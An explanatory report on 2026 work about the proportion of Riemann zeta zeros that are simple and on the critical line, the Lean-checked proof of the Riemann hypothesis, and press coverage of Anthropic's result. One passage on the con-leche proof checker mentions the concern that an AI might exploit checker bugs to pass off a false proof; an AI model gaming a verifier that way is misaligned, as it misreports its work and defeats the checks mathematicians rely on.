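For two zeros on the line, at x and y, the inner product is k(x − y), where k is the Fourier transform of the window. The inner product equals 1 when the zeros coincide. With a flat window, it equals the overlap in Claude's matrix.

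For a pair of zeros off the critical line, Lamzouri replaces the two vectors with g = (f_z + f_z̄)/2 and h = (f_z − f_z̄)/2i. The squared length of g is 1 more than that of h, however far the zeros are from the line.

He then multiplies each vector by a copy of itself in a second variable and adds up the results, counting zeros with multiplicity:

F(u, v) = Σ f_z(u) · f_z(v).

A simple off-line pair contributes 2g(u)g(v) − 2h(u)h(v), which has one positive and one negative part, as in the matrix. The squared length of F is the sum of k(z − s)² over all ordered pairs of zeros z and s. This is a version of Montgomery's sum, and with the cosine window it is about 1.3275N, where N is now the number of zeros up to height T.

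Let S be the number of simple zeros on the line. Let B be the number of off-line pairs plus the number of multiple zeros on the line, with each location counted once. Lamzouri builds an ordered set of perpendicular directions. The first B directions span the vectors of the multiple zeros and the g of each pair. The next S extend the span to the vectors of the simple zeros on the line, and the last ones extend it to the h of each pair.

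For each direction ψ, let a be the component of F along ψ(u)ψ(v). These numbers always add up to N. By Bessel's inequality, their squares add up to at most the squared length of F. Lamzouri bounds the squares from below in each group:

- In the first group, the numbers add up to at least 2B, because every multiple zero or off-line pair counts as at least two zeros. Since a² ≥ 4a − 4, their squares add up to at least four times their sum minus 4B, and so to at least twice their sum.
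- In the second group, a² ≥ 2a − 1, so the squares add up to at least twice the sum minus S.
- In the last group, none of the numbers is positive, so the squares add up to at least twice the sum.

Together, these bounds show that the squared length of F is at least 2N − S. Therefore

S ≥ 2N − 1.3275N = 0.6725N.

In the earlier example of eight simple and two double zeros without overlaps, the numbers are eight 1s and two 2s. Their squares add up to 16, and the inequality gives 24 − 16 = 8 simple zeros, which is the actual number.

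Claude's proof uses the same two facts about squares, but it also needs von Neumann's trace inequality to limit how much the zeros on and off the line can cancel. Lamzouri doesn't need the inequality because cancellation doesn't change the total of the numbers a. He also doesn't need a family of about N test frequencies or estimates for zeros just outside the range.

For the value 1.3275N, Lamzouri relies on the unconditional pair correlation formula of Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. Each term in that formula has an extra factor, 4/(4 − (ρ − ρ′)²), which the inequality doesn't allow. To remove it, he multiplies each term by 1 − (ρ − ρ′)²/4, which he does by applying the formula once to his test function and once to its second derivative. The second result is smaller by a factor of about (log T)², so it doesn't affect the constant.

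AxiomProver, an AI system from the company Axiom Math, wrote a complete Lean proof of the inequality, but its Lean proof of the theorem about zeta assumes the pair correlation formula and the standard count of the zeros. Anthropic's Lean files prove the results they need from the primes, so they remain the more complete check.

### Simple, on the line, or both

Lamzouri's method also gives two estimates that Claude's paper doesn't contain:

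- The share of zeros that are simple and the share that are on the line average at least 83.62%.
- At least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both.

The first estimate means that if only 67.25% of the zeros were simple, essentially all of them would have to be on the line, and vice versa. At least one of the two proportions must be 83.62% or more, but the method doesn't show which.

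The 12-zero examples show why. With eight simple and two double zeros on the line, the number of simple zeros is eight and the number of zeros on the line is 12. If a pair of simple off-line zeros extremely close to the line replaces each double zero, the counts become 12 and eight. Both arrangements have a squared length of 16, and in both the two counts add up to 20, which is exactly the minimum that Lamzouri's inequality gives, 3 × 12 − 16.

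The second estimate is that at most 11.24% of the zeros are both multiple and off the line. Two double zeros very close to the line, one on each side, give a value of a near 4, whereas a pair of simple zeros gives a value near 2. Lamzouri therefore replaces a² ≥ 4a − 4, which is exact at a = 2, with a similar inequality that is exact at a = 2 + √2, or about 3.41.

In the version of their paper dated 8 June 2026, two months before Claude's result, Baluyot and colleagues derive both kinds of estimate under their assumption that the zeros lie in a narrow box around the line. Lamzouri notes that, as the box shrinks, their method gives the same 83.62% for the average and a slightly higher 89.08% for zeros that are simple or on the line.

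*More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Cobeli and Zaharescu, 2026) raised the unconditional figure from 88.76% to 88.893%, just above the eight ninths (88.889%) that Soundararajan had obtained under the box assumption. Knausgård then reached 88.931%.

### Raising 67.25%

The cosine window is the best choice for Claude's and Lamzouri's inequalities, but both inequalities are loose because they allow the simple zeros on the line not to overlap at all. If some overlap is unavoidable, it uses up part of the fixed total of 1.3275N, leaving less for multiple zeros and off-line pairs.

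Wang (2026) was the first to use this, in *Proportions of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, dated 22 September. With the cosine window, at least two of any three nearby zeros must overlap. Wang divided the simple zeros into groups of three and proved a minimum overlap for each group that spans at most about 3.72 average gaps. That minimum is about 7 parts in 10 million, so the proportion rose by only 0.0000067 percentage points. The gain has no practical importance, but it showed that 67.25007% wasn't the limit of the method.

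Knausgård's October gain was more than 15,000 times larger. A computer-assisted inequality shows that eight consecutive zeros can't be close together and also have very little overlap. Since the average gap is fixed, most groups of eight can't be very spread out, so they must overlap.

Knausgård also chose a window that makes these overlaps larger. The flat window wouldn't work, because it gives no overlap between zeros spaced exactly one average gap apart. The new window alone gives about 67.21%, less than the cosine window, but the overlaps raise this to 67.353%. For distinct zeros, Knausgård used another window and an inequality for seven consecutive zeros, which gives double zeros more weight than simple ones. That window alone gives 83.36%, and the overlaps raise this to 83.90%.

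| Paper (2026) | Simple and on the line | Distinct | Simple, on the line, or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Furman, August | 67.250070% | 83.625035% | – |
| Lamzouri, September | 67.250070% | 83.625035% | 88.762% |
| Wang, September | 67.250077% | 83.625038% | – |
| Cobeli and Zaharescu, October | – | – | 88.893% |
| Knausgård, October | 67.353% | 83.900% | 88.931% |

Many people were working on the same constant. Knausgård lists about a dozen other reported values between 67.300% and 67.3492%, but had not verified them. G. Freund posted the highest in a draft change to a public code repository. Freund had also independently found one of Knausgård's main steps, which is to pair off zeros that are very close together and treat the rest separately.

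One report claims a much higher figure, 79.62%. It uses sums of powers of the eigenvalues, up to the sixth, so the 68.2% ceiling for pair correlation doesn't rule out this figure. But its authors describe the result as a candidate and say they haven't verified the analytic part, which is the difficult part. Claude had found that evaluating even the sum of fourth powers depends on unproved statements about pairs of primes.

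This leaves 67.353% as the best proved figure before Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The Lean proof of the 67.353% figure is less complete than the one for Claude's theorem because it has three extra axioms, one for each of the paper's computer-assisted inequalities. Each axiom records that a search program returned "true", and Lean's kernel doesn't check those searches. Knausgård calls the work "an experiment in AI-assisted mathematical research".

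Knausgård shows that, with the same window, inequalities for eight consecutive zeros can't prove more than 67.357%, and no bound on the overlaps of simple zeros can give more than 67.383%. Other windows might do better, but they are still subject to the ceiling of about 68.2%. Two months of work had closed only about a ninth of the gap between Claude's figure and that ceiling.

### Short intervals and other questions

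The zeros in a short stretch near height T could be unusual without much affecting the proportion for all the zeros up to T. In *Simple critical zeros and distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Wang (2026) studied the zeros with heights between T and T + T^θ, where θ is less than 1. For T = 1 trillion and θ = 3/4, this is a stretch of length 1 billion.

Wang proved a version of the pair correlation formula for these intervals and inserted it into Lamzouri's inequality. In a shorter interval, the waves from different prime powers complete fewer turns, so they cancel only for prime powers up to about T^θ. The window must then be shorter too, and the guaranteed proportion of zeros that are simple and on the line falls to

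2 − θ/2 − (1/√2) cot(θ/√2).

This is 59.3% at θ = 0.9, 41.9% at θ = 0.75 and 13.4% at θ = 0.6. It reaches zero at about θ = 0.5501.

The range of intervals is only slightly wider than before. Steuding proved in 2002 that a positive proportion of the zeros are simple and on the line when θ is at least 0.552. Anatoly Karatsuba had reached intervals as short as about T^0.33 in the 1980s for zeros on the line that may be multiple, but without a numerical proportion. Wang's main contribution is therefore the explicit percentages. The method covers shorter intervals for distinct zeros, giving a positive proportion at every θ above 0. At θ = 1/4, for example, at least 24.58% of the zeros are distinct.

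*The distribution of small gaps between zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) applies the unconditional pair correlation sum to gaps between neighbouring zeros. The key step is to remove a small set of zeros from the sum and bound the effect. If the set includes one zero of an off-line pair, it must also include the other, so that the remaining zeros stay symmetric about the critical line. In *Isolated zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Lamzouri used the same symmetry and an approximation to the cosine window to prove two further theorems about the zeros of zeta itself.

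*Nontrivial Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function and Its Derivative* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another November paper, cites Claude's result and Lamzouri's proof but doesn't build on them. It presents an elementary argument for the Riemann hypothesis itself, separate from the Lean proof that Alpöge released. The paper studies the factor E(s) in the equation ζ(s) = E(s)ζ(1 − s). Above a height of about 6.29, this factor has absolute value 1 only on the critical line. That fact alone doesn't locate the zeros, because ζ(s) and ζ(1 − s) are both 0 at any nontrivial zero, so the equation holds there whatever the size of E(s).

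### Could mathematicians have proved it in 2000?

Ye's proof, dated 16 November, gives the same 67.25% for zeta and for any fixed Dirichlet L-function. It combines methods from two papers, both of which their authors worked on at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in spring 2000. Bombieri lectured there on Weil's form that semester, and M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu finished their paper on pair correlation. Ye says someone could have combined the two to prove the theorem "26 years before Claude".

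Murty and Zaharescu's method gives the sum over pairs of zeros without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Ye starts from their contour integral, which turns a sum over zeros into a sum over prime powers. Ye then divides the range of integration into short pieces, each centred on a whole number. Only that whole number matters within its piece, so each prime power contributes separately. Ye adds up these contributions using an elementary estimate from the prime factors of binomial coefficients, without needing the prime number theorem.

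Bombieri's paper gives the method for counting off-line pairs. In Ye's version, a pair of zeros with multiplicity m corresponds to the 2×2 matrix with rows (0, m) and (m, 0). Its eigenvalues are m and −m, so each pair contributes at most one positive eigenvalue.

Ye then makes the same split as Claude, with the simple zeros on the line in P and everything else in Q. As before, Q₋ contains the negative eigenvalues of Q with their signs reversed. To limit the cancellation between P and Q₋, Ye introduces the projection E onto the directions of P and expands

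‖P − Q₋ − E‖² ≥ 0.

Since P has trace S and rank at most S, this shows, without using von Neumann's inequality, that ‖P − Q₋‖² is at least S − 2 tr Q₋. The positive eigenvalues of Q satisfy q² ≥ 4q − 4, as in Claude's proof, and the rest of the argument gives the same bound as Lamzouri's.

The paper shows that the theorem didn't depend on any tool discovered after 2000. It is weaker evidence that mathematicians at the time could easily have found the proof, because Ye wrote it three months after Claude's and already knew that the two methods fit together and how to divide the zeros between P and Q. Bombieri's observation concerned negative eigenvalues and didn't involve a sum over pairs of zeros.

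The history also suggests that the combination wasn't obvious. Nobody published it in 26 years, and Goldston's group spent almost two years trying to weaken the assumption in Montgomery's argument without finding it. The new parts of Claude's proof were therefore the connection between two existing lines of work and the short inequality that made that connection effective.

### How experts judged the idea

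Two days after the announcement, Maynard said that the problem "was in need of a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. He also told Howlett that the AI appeared to have made "a genuinely interesting mathematical contribution". Ye's paper qualifies the word "new", but connecting two known methods can itself be a new idea. The papers that followed support Maynard's judgement, because they used Claude's way of counting zeros, or Lamzouri's version of it, to prove things that Claude hadn't.

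Pearce-Crump explains that Claude's proof is global, because it uses positivity over the whole family of zeros at once. The older methods of Selberg, Levinson and Atkinson are local, because each constructs a function that detects zeros on the line and then estimates its average size. Lamzouri, whose own proof made much of Claude's machinery unnecessary, still calls the result a "breakthrough".

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more interested in what the result showed about AI. He told Howlett it was further evidence that AI can do "interesting mathematical research" rather than only solve "specific problems that are fed into it".

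The record of the search largely supports this distinction, because E2 abandoned the approach it was given and found one that worked. The step from one half to two thirds was closer to an assigned problem, because Sumner had named the target.

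## What remains of the result now that the Riemann hypothesis is proved?

On 20 November 2026, 102 days after Anthropic's August announcement, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, that every nontrivial zero is on the critical line. This raises the proven share of zeros on the line from 67.2% to 100%. The hypothesis doesn't imply that the zeros are simple, so the proof doesn't make the August bounds for simple and distinct zeros trivial. But older theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold unconditionally and give higher figures for both. What remains of the August result is mostly its method, which has only a few uses beyond the zeta function.

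### What the November proof covers

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no readable proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that his written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean files also prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which states that every zero of such a function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2.

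*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the route. The proof works with sums over prime powers. For zeta, the basic one is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + 1.5772y,

summed over n up to y. The last two terms cancel the sum's smooth growth. What is left is the constant log 2π, about 1.838, plus a wave from each zero and some tiny terms. At y = 10, for example, G is about 1.861. If all the zeros are on the line, the waves together can't exceed about 0.046 times the square root of y, which is 0.146 here.

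A zero with real part 0.7 would instead add a wave that grows like y^0.7. The wave swings up as well as down, so an upper limit on G is enough to rule it out. Alpöge's proof establishes such a limit, of roughly x^(1/2 + 9ε) for any small ε, on a combination of these sums. The limit holds throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, with Y as large as we like. With ε = 0.01 the limit is x^0.59, which a wave growing like x^0.7 would eventually exceed. So no zero can lie to the right of the line or, by symmetry, to the left.

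The hard part is proving the limit, which requires tools from the theory of Galois representations and chains of about √x theta lifts. A theta lift carries highly symmetric functions, called automorphic forms, from one symmetry group to another. On the day of the release, Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Claude's August proof needed almost no mathematics newer than the 1970s.

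### How mathematicians checked it

Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files on the day of the release and found no errors. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, as in August. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that two independently written kernels accepted the full exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda took 28 minutes and con-leche took a little over three minutes.

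Joachim Breitner had only just created the proof checker con-leche. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library, endorsed the statement. By then dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools had also confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted before Alpöge's proof existed. The August files had received much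 less outside checking.

The joint statement doesn't mention Dirichlet L-functions, and Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) noted on 26 November that the Lean groups had certified only the original hypothesis. But the generalised version is one of five theorems in the same files, and Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo each checked all five. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes Rubinstein's checks.

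On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it the next day, after a five-hour run.

Mathematicians are still a long way from understanding the argument. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the case of zeta, with help from several AI models. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Hundreds of mathematicians attended Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

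Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still lacked recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution. Under the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Alpöge has released only code and a short note, so the two years have probably not begun.

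### Did it use the August work?

Nobody seems to have said whether the November proof uses anything from the August one, but the published descriptions suggest that their main ideas are different. Alpöge dates the first steps of the November proof to 6 October, almost two months after the August announcement. He calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Stepanov's method builds an auxiliary function that vanishes to high order at the points being counted. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute for this vanishing in chains of theta lifts.

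The August and October proofs both use the explicit formula, and one step of the October proof seems to concern the positivity of Weil's form, from which Claude built its matrix in August. But number theorists have used the formula and the form for decades, so this overlap isn't evidence that one proof came from the other. Alpöge also thanks Jarred Sumner and Ralph Furman, who both worked on the August result, but doesn't say what they contributed.

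A bound on proportions would also not help in the last stage of the November proof, which has to exclude every zero off the line. If the August work helped, it probably did so earlier, in the search for ideas.

Maynard and Anthropic expected in August that those techniques wouldn't lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and so far they have been right, since the November proof appears to rest on others. Terence Tao's much broader forecast failed. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said on a podcast in October, five weeks before the proof, that AI still couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis, and predicted that people and AI together would make further progress around 2050.

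### Simple and distinct zeros

The August theorem limits how many of the zeros on the line can be multiple, which the Riemann hypothesis alone doesn't do.

How much of the result remains depends on the version of the theorem. *67% of the zeroes are on the line*, a five-page account of the August proof, counts each zero on the line once, whether or not it is simple. Now that all the zeros are known to be on the line, this version implies only that the number of distinct zeros is at least 67.25% of the total. The version for simple zeros, which Claude's instances added after the first draft, has kept more of its value.

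But Montgomery and Taylor had already proved, assuming the hypothesis, that at least 67.25% of the zeros are simple. In 2013 Bui and Heath-Brown proved a stronger bound of 19/27, or about 70.4%, under the same assumption. Both results now hold unconditionally. The second exceeds 68.2%, the most that any refinement of Claude's inequality could have proved.

For distinct zeros, we can combine 19/27 with the work of Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat. Their 67.92% for simple zeros comes from showing, under the hypothesis, that the squares of the multiplicities add up to at most 1.3208N. For every whole number m,

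1/m ≥ 5/6 − m/6,

and at m = 1 the left side is larger by 1/3. Now add this up over all N zeros, counting a zero of multiplicity m as m zeros. The left side becomes the number of distinct zeros, because each one contributes m × 1/m = 1. The sum of m over all the zeros is the sum of the squared multiplicities. The number of distinct zeros is therefore at least

(5/6 + (1/3)(19/27) − 1.3208/6) N ≈ 0.848N.

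In the earlier example of eight simple and two double zeros, the same inequality gives 10 + 8/3 − 16/6 = 10 distinct zeros, which is the exact number.

| Source of the bound for zeta | Simple zeros, at least | Distinct zeros, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's theorem, August | 67.25% | 83.62% |
| Knausgård, October | 67.35% | 83.90% |
| Earlier theorems that had assumed the hypothesis | 70.37% | 84.77% |

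The August constants are therefore no longer records in either column, and neither are the later improvements. The bounds on the proportion of zeros that are simple, on the line, or both are now trivial, because that proportion is 100%. Lamzouri's average of the two proportions now gives only the same 67.25% for simple zeros.

No one has yet proved that all the zeros are simple, or even that the proportion of simple zeros tends to 100%, which the pair correlation conjecture would imply.

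### Dirichlet L-functions and the derivative of ξ

The November proof also puts all the nontrivial zeros of every primitive Dirichlet L-function on the critical line. For simple zeros, the clearest comparison is the average over many such functions. The August figure was 81.1%, and the 93.5% that used to depend on the generalised hypothesis now holds unconditionally. The two averages use different weights, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure the improvement.

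For a single Dirichlet L-function, the August constants are closer to the best available. The 19/27 theorem is about zeta, and extending it to another function would mean redoing its long mollifier calculation. The approach of Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat should carry over more easily. It uses the pair correlation formula up to 1, which has the same main terms for each fixed function. It also uses the nonnegativity of F, which holds for any set of zeros on the line. This approach would give 67.92% for simple zeros and (3 − 1.3208)/2, or 83.96%, for distinct ones, both only slightly above Claude's figures.

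Claude's August figure of 86.9% for simple zeros of ξ′, the derivative of the completed zeta function, may still be the best known. The Riemann hypothesis implies that all the zeros of ξ′ are also on the critical line, so Farmer, Gonek and Lee's lower figure of 85.8% is now unconditional.

### Is the method still useful?

For zeta itself, the method is now mostly unnecessary. Claude's main step handled pairs of zeros off the critical line, and we now know that zeta has none. Montgomery's original argument therefore works as it stands, and it is shorter.

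The short proofs are still useful as explanations. A reader can learn why most zeros are on the line from Claude's argument, or Lamzouri's, in a few pages of linear algebra and classical number theory. Nobody can yet follow the proof that all the zeros are on the line so easily, though this may change quickly, given how much shorter the Lean proof became in five days. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist's blog post, argues more generally that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not being first to a proof by "button pressing".

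The method is more useful for functions that have zeros off the line, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis cannot settle what proportion of their zeros are on it. Lamzouri used Claude's way of counting to get the 31% figure for combinations of two Dirichlet L-functions, including the Davenport–Heilbronn function. The November proof might help to raise that figure, since it locates all the zeros of the two functions being combined. It also proves one of the two assumptions behind Bombieri and Hejhal's theorem that the proportion is 100% for suitable combinations of Dirichlet L-functions. The other, about the gaps between zeros, is still unproved.

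Claude's inequality guarantees nothing for the L-functions of elliptic curves, which have degree two. These are among the L-functions that the November proof doesn't cover, where the result would most obviously be useful. Alpöge expects his own method to extend to what he calls the Extended Riemann Hypothesis. Extending Claude's method that far would first require evaluating the pair correlation of these L-functions over a wider range, and the obstacle is the same unsolved problem about pairs of primes that limits the method for zeta.

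## How did Scientific American and other outlets report it?

On 12 August, two days after Anthropic's announcement, *Scientific American* published an article by Joseph Howlett headlined "No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem". Howlett explained the theorem's limits well and asked two mathematicians outside Anthropic to judge it, but he misdescribed the search. Most other outlets worked from Anthropic's documents and usually got the order of events right, but they interviewed no independent mathematicians.

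### Howlett's warning

Howlett began by saying that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was accurate, because Claude's theorem has no bearing on the hypothesis. It remained accurate for 100 days, until Alpöge announced the proof, which MoveTheNeedle.news covered in November in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

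The headline denied something that Anthropic had never claimed. The second paragraph of Anthropic's announcement said that Claude "didn't succeed". The denial was still useful because other headlines had already announced a breakthrough on the hypothesis. But people who read only the headline don't learn what the result was. The 67.2% figure first appears in the article's eighth paragraph.

Howlett also warned that Claude's problem sounds so much like the Riemann hypothesis that it is "a bit misleading". He cited Maynard's judgement of the methods and noted that even a 100% result could leave exceptions.

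The technology site TechSpot got this explanation wrong a day later. Its article *Anthropic's Claude tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis and found something new* (2026) said that checking more and more zeros can't rule out exceptions further along, because these could exist "without changing the results of any finite calculation". That is true of computations such as the one covering the first 12 trillion zeros. But Claude's theorem is about the proportion in the limit, not a finite calculation. It leaves room for exceptions because infinitely many zeros can still make up 0% of the total.

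Howlett's description of the zeta function is loose. He wrote that any input gives an infinite sum that adds up to another number, but the sum doesn't converge at any of the zeros Claude was counting. He also left out the trivial zeros at −2, −4 and so on, so the Riemann hypothesis as he stated it is false. Such shortcuts are common in a three-minute article, and they don't distort the August result.

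His statement that AI had made its "first major advance" on the distribution of prime numbers is more misleading. The theorem is about zeros, and it doesn't improve the known limits on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Those limits depend on the zeros furthest to the right, and the theorem doesn't restrict where the remaining third of the zeros can be.

### His account of the search

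According to Howlett, Claude tried 650 ideas and "coordinated each approach by delegating the vetting work" to 60 other instances of itself. Anthropic's post described these as separate stages, in which the 650 ideas failed before the 60 subagents started. Howlett may have combined the stages because the two numbers are close together in the post.

The mistake also misrepresents what the subagents did. Only 13 of the 60 were checkers. Another 30 looked for new ideas and failed, and the two main ideas came from subagents. Anthropic had given this breakdown in a footnote, but Howlett's readers would think that one Claude had the ideas and 60 assistants checked them.

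Howlett wrote that Claude "quickly gave up" on the hypothesis and "turned to a similar-sounding question". Claude was sceptical at the start of the second session, but it spent most of a day on the hypothesis before E2 began. The theorem about proportions came from the coordinator asking E2 to limit the number of off-line pairs, not from a decision to drop one problem for another.

Claude's own account, in the appendix to the first version of its paper, errs in the other direction by making the discovery sound more accidental than it was. The coordinator had already asked about proportions in E2's brief.

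Howlett also attributed the attempt to "a team at Anthropic", whereas the announcement named one person, Jarred Sumner. Howlett suggested that the team chose Claude because it can't get bored, but Anthropic gave no such reason. In *Anthropic没能证明黎曼猜想，但60个子智能体破了科研纪录*, an article for the financial news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reported that the idea came to Sumner on a morning run, a detail that isn't in the announcement.

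Howlett described the human contribution as little more than encouragement, which was close to Anthropic's own wording. But according to Claude's appendix, Sumner also asked whether the constant could go higher than one half, a question that led to E2-pairs and the two-thirds theorem. Neither Howlett nor any of the other August reports discussed here mentioned that question.

### Which outlets called it a breakthrough on the hypothesis?

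The first Chinese reports appeared within hours of the announcement. One came from AI寒武纪, an account on the messaging platform WeChat, and was republished by 凤凰网 and the financial site Wallstreetcn on the morning of 11 August. Its headline said that a mysterious internal model had made a breakthrough on the Riemann hypothesis. Its first sentence attributed this claim to Anthropic, although Anthropic's post doesn't contain the word "breakthrough". A few lines later, the article said that Claude hadn't proved the hypothesis.

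Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) had the same fault. The only 167-year-old problem in the story is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The article itself explained that Claude had improved a bound on "a closely related question". It first appeared on Channel Insider's sister site eWeek.

Two other Chinese articles rejected the idea that the hypothesis was now 67.2% proved. The technology publication APPSO wrote one of them, *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，数学家却看懵了* (2026), which appeared on 凤凰网. In a subheading, APPSO asked whether Claude had really cut a large piece off the hypothesis's "health bar", as in a video game. It answered that mathematics isn't a progress bar and that 67.2% doesn't mean only 32.8% remains.

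The other was on the business site Huxiu. In *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，却刷新了沉寂数十年的数学下界*, 冷眸 (2026) gave the same warning and supported it with details from Claude's paper, including the ceiling of about 68.2% and the wider pair correlation data needed to reach 70%, 80% or 90%. Readers could see from these why the same method wouldn't simply continue to 100%.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (September 2026) was vaguer. It described Claude's result as a major improvement on "decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis" but didn't explain what Claude had improved or give either figure, 41.6% or 67.2%.

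| Outlet | Date | What the headline reported | Caution about the hypothesis | Outside mathematicians quoted on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网, article by APPSO | 11 August | Claude failed, but mathematicians were dumbfounded | 67.2% is not a progress bar | None |
| 凤凰网 and Wallstreetcn, article by AI寒武纪 | 11 August | Breakthrough on the hypothesis | Anthropic doesn't expect the methods to prove it | None |
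| Yicai, article by 吕 | 11 August | Hypothesis unproved, but 60 subagents broke a record | Anthropic doesn't expect the methods to prove it | None |
| Huxiu, article by 冷眸 | 11 August | Claude failed, but improved an old bound | 67.2% is not a progress bar, and the method has a ceiling | None |
| *Scientific American*, article by Howlett | 12 August | AI didn't solve the problem | Even 100% wouldn't prove it | Maynard and Sutherland |
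| TechSpot | 13 August | Claude found something new instead | A higher percentage doesn't prove it | Maynard and Sutherland, from *Scientific American* |
| Channel Insider | 17 August | Breakthrough on a 167-year-old problem | Anthropic doesn't expect the methods to prove it | None |
| Axios | 8 September | AI is changing mathematics | Only that the prize was still on offer | Sutherland, in words Howlett had published |

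Every August article in the table gave 41.6% and 67.2% as its main figures. Huxiu also gave the more exact 0.6725 and explained that the theorem covers simple zeros on the line, which makes it stronger than readers would gather from the headline figure.

### Where the expert opinions came from

Howlett's interviews with Maynard and Sutherland supplied nearly all the outside opinion in this coverage. TechSpot repeated two comments from Maynard, crediting the first to *Scientific American*, and one from Sutherland. Nearly four weeks later, Axios used part of the same Sutherland comment without naming the magazine. A reader of all three articles could mistake the repeated comments for independent support for the result, gathered by several reporters.

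TechSpot attributed some of Howlett's wording to Anthropic. Anthropic had quoted Sumner's encouragement as "believe in yourself", which Howlett changed to "believe in itself" while keeping the quotation marks. TechSpot printed the altered phrase as Anthropic's account, along with Howlett's statement that Claude "turned to" another question. TechSpot described the subagents more accurately than Howlett did, reporting that they explored different approaches as well as checking the work.

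APPSO wrote in its headline that mathematicians were dumbfounded, but its article quoted no mathematician who said so. It named Conrey and Goldston only as people who had read the paper at short notice. It also showed a picture of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had recently won a Fields Medal and joined OpenAI, but reported no opinion from him about Claude's theorem.

Yicai quoted a prominent mathematician, Timothy Gowers, praising an earlier OpenAI result, a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Yicai used Claude's theorem mainly as one example of a wider trend, alongside other AI results and well-known scientists moving to AI companies.

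### What the articles took from Anthropic

Huxiu's report covered the mathematics in more detail than any other August article, though it was openly based on Anthropic's post and Claude's paper. Huxiu read the paper's section on what the results don't mean, whereas AI寒武纪 mostly followed the post. Anthropic's documents contained enough to explain the theorem, but not an independent judgement of its importance.

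Some of the confusion began in Anthropic's post, which described the bound as the fraction of zeros "that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis". The hypothesis is a statement about all the zeros at once, so a single zero can't satisfy it. AI寒武纪 and Yicai both translated the phrase almost word for word. The wording makes 67.2% sound like a measure of how much of the hypothesis is true, which is close to the progress-bar reading that APPSO and Huxiu warned against.

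The post also described the discovery as combining papers by several mathematicians. Huxiu argued from this that AI might be useful in science because knowledge is scattered across papers from different periods, people have time to read only a few of them, and a model can search for new connections on a much larger scale. APPSO likewise wrote that Claude had followed one line of research and linked it to Bombieri's 2000 paper.

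The record of the search doesn't support this account very well. E2 had no internet access and worked out Bombieri's observation for itself. Claude may have learned about these papers in training, and the coordinator's later brief to E2-pairs did start from Montgomery's argument. But the first idea didn't come from a literature search, and the subagents downloaded papers mostly to check whether the result was new.

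Errors in the post spread in the same way. Anthropic's first account of the earlier mathematics left out Aryan, and so did articles by AI寒武纪, APPSO and Huxiu, all published before the correction of 13 August. Channel Insider's list of the mathematicians behind the result still omitted Aryan on 17 August, although eWeek may have published the text earlier.

APPSO also broadened one of Anthropic's cautions. Anthropic had written that it didn't expect the techniques Claude used to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and so far that has held up. APPSO wrote that Anthropic knew AI was still an enormous distance from proving it. Anthropic hadn't made that forecast about AI in general, and it proved wrong in a little over three months.

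### How the articles described the agents

Sumner's encouragement was one of the most popular details. Anthropic had written only that it "seems to have helped". AI寒武纪 kept this qualification, but APPSO ended its account by crediting the repeated encouragement with keeping Claude going. Channel Insider left out the encouragement and said that an employee with "little mathematical training" gave the model one prompt and then let it work autonomously for a day and a half. This makes the search sound more independent than it was, since Sumner sent messages throughout. Anthropic had called him a non-mathematician, which doesn't show how much training he had.

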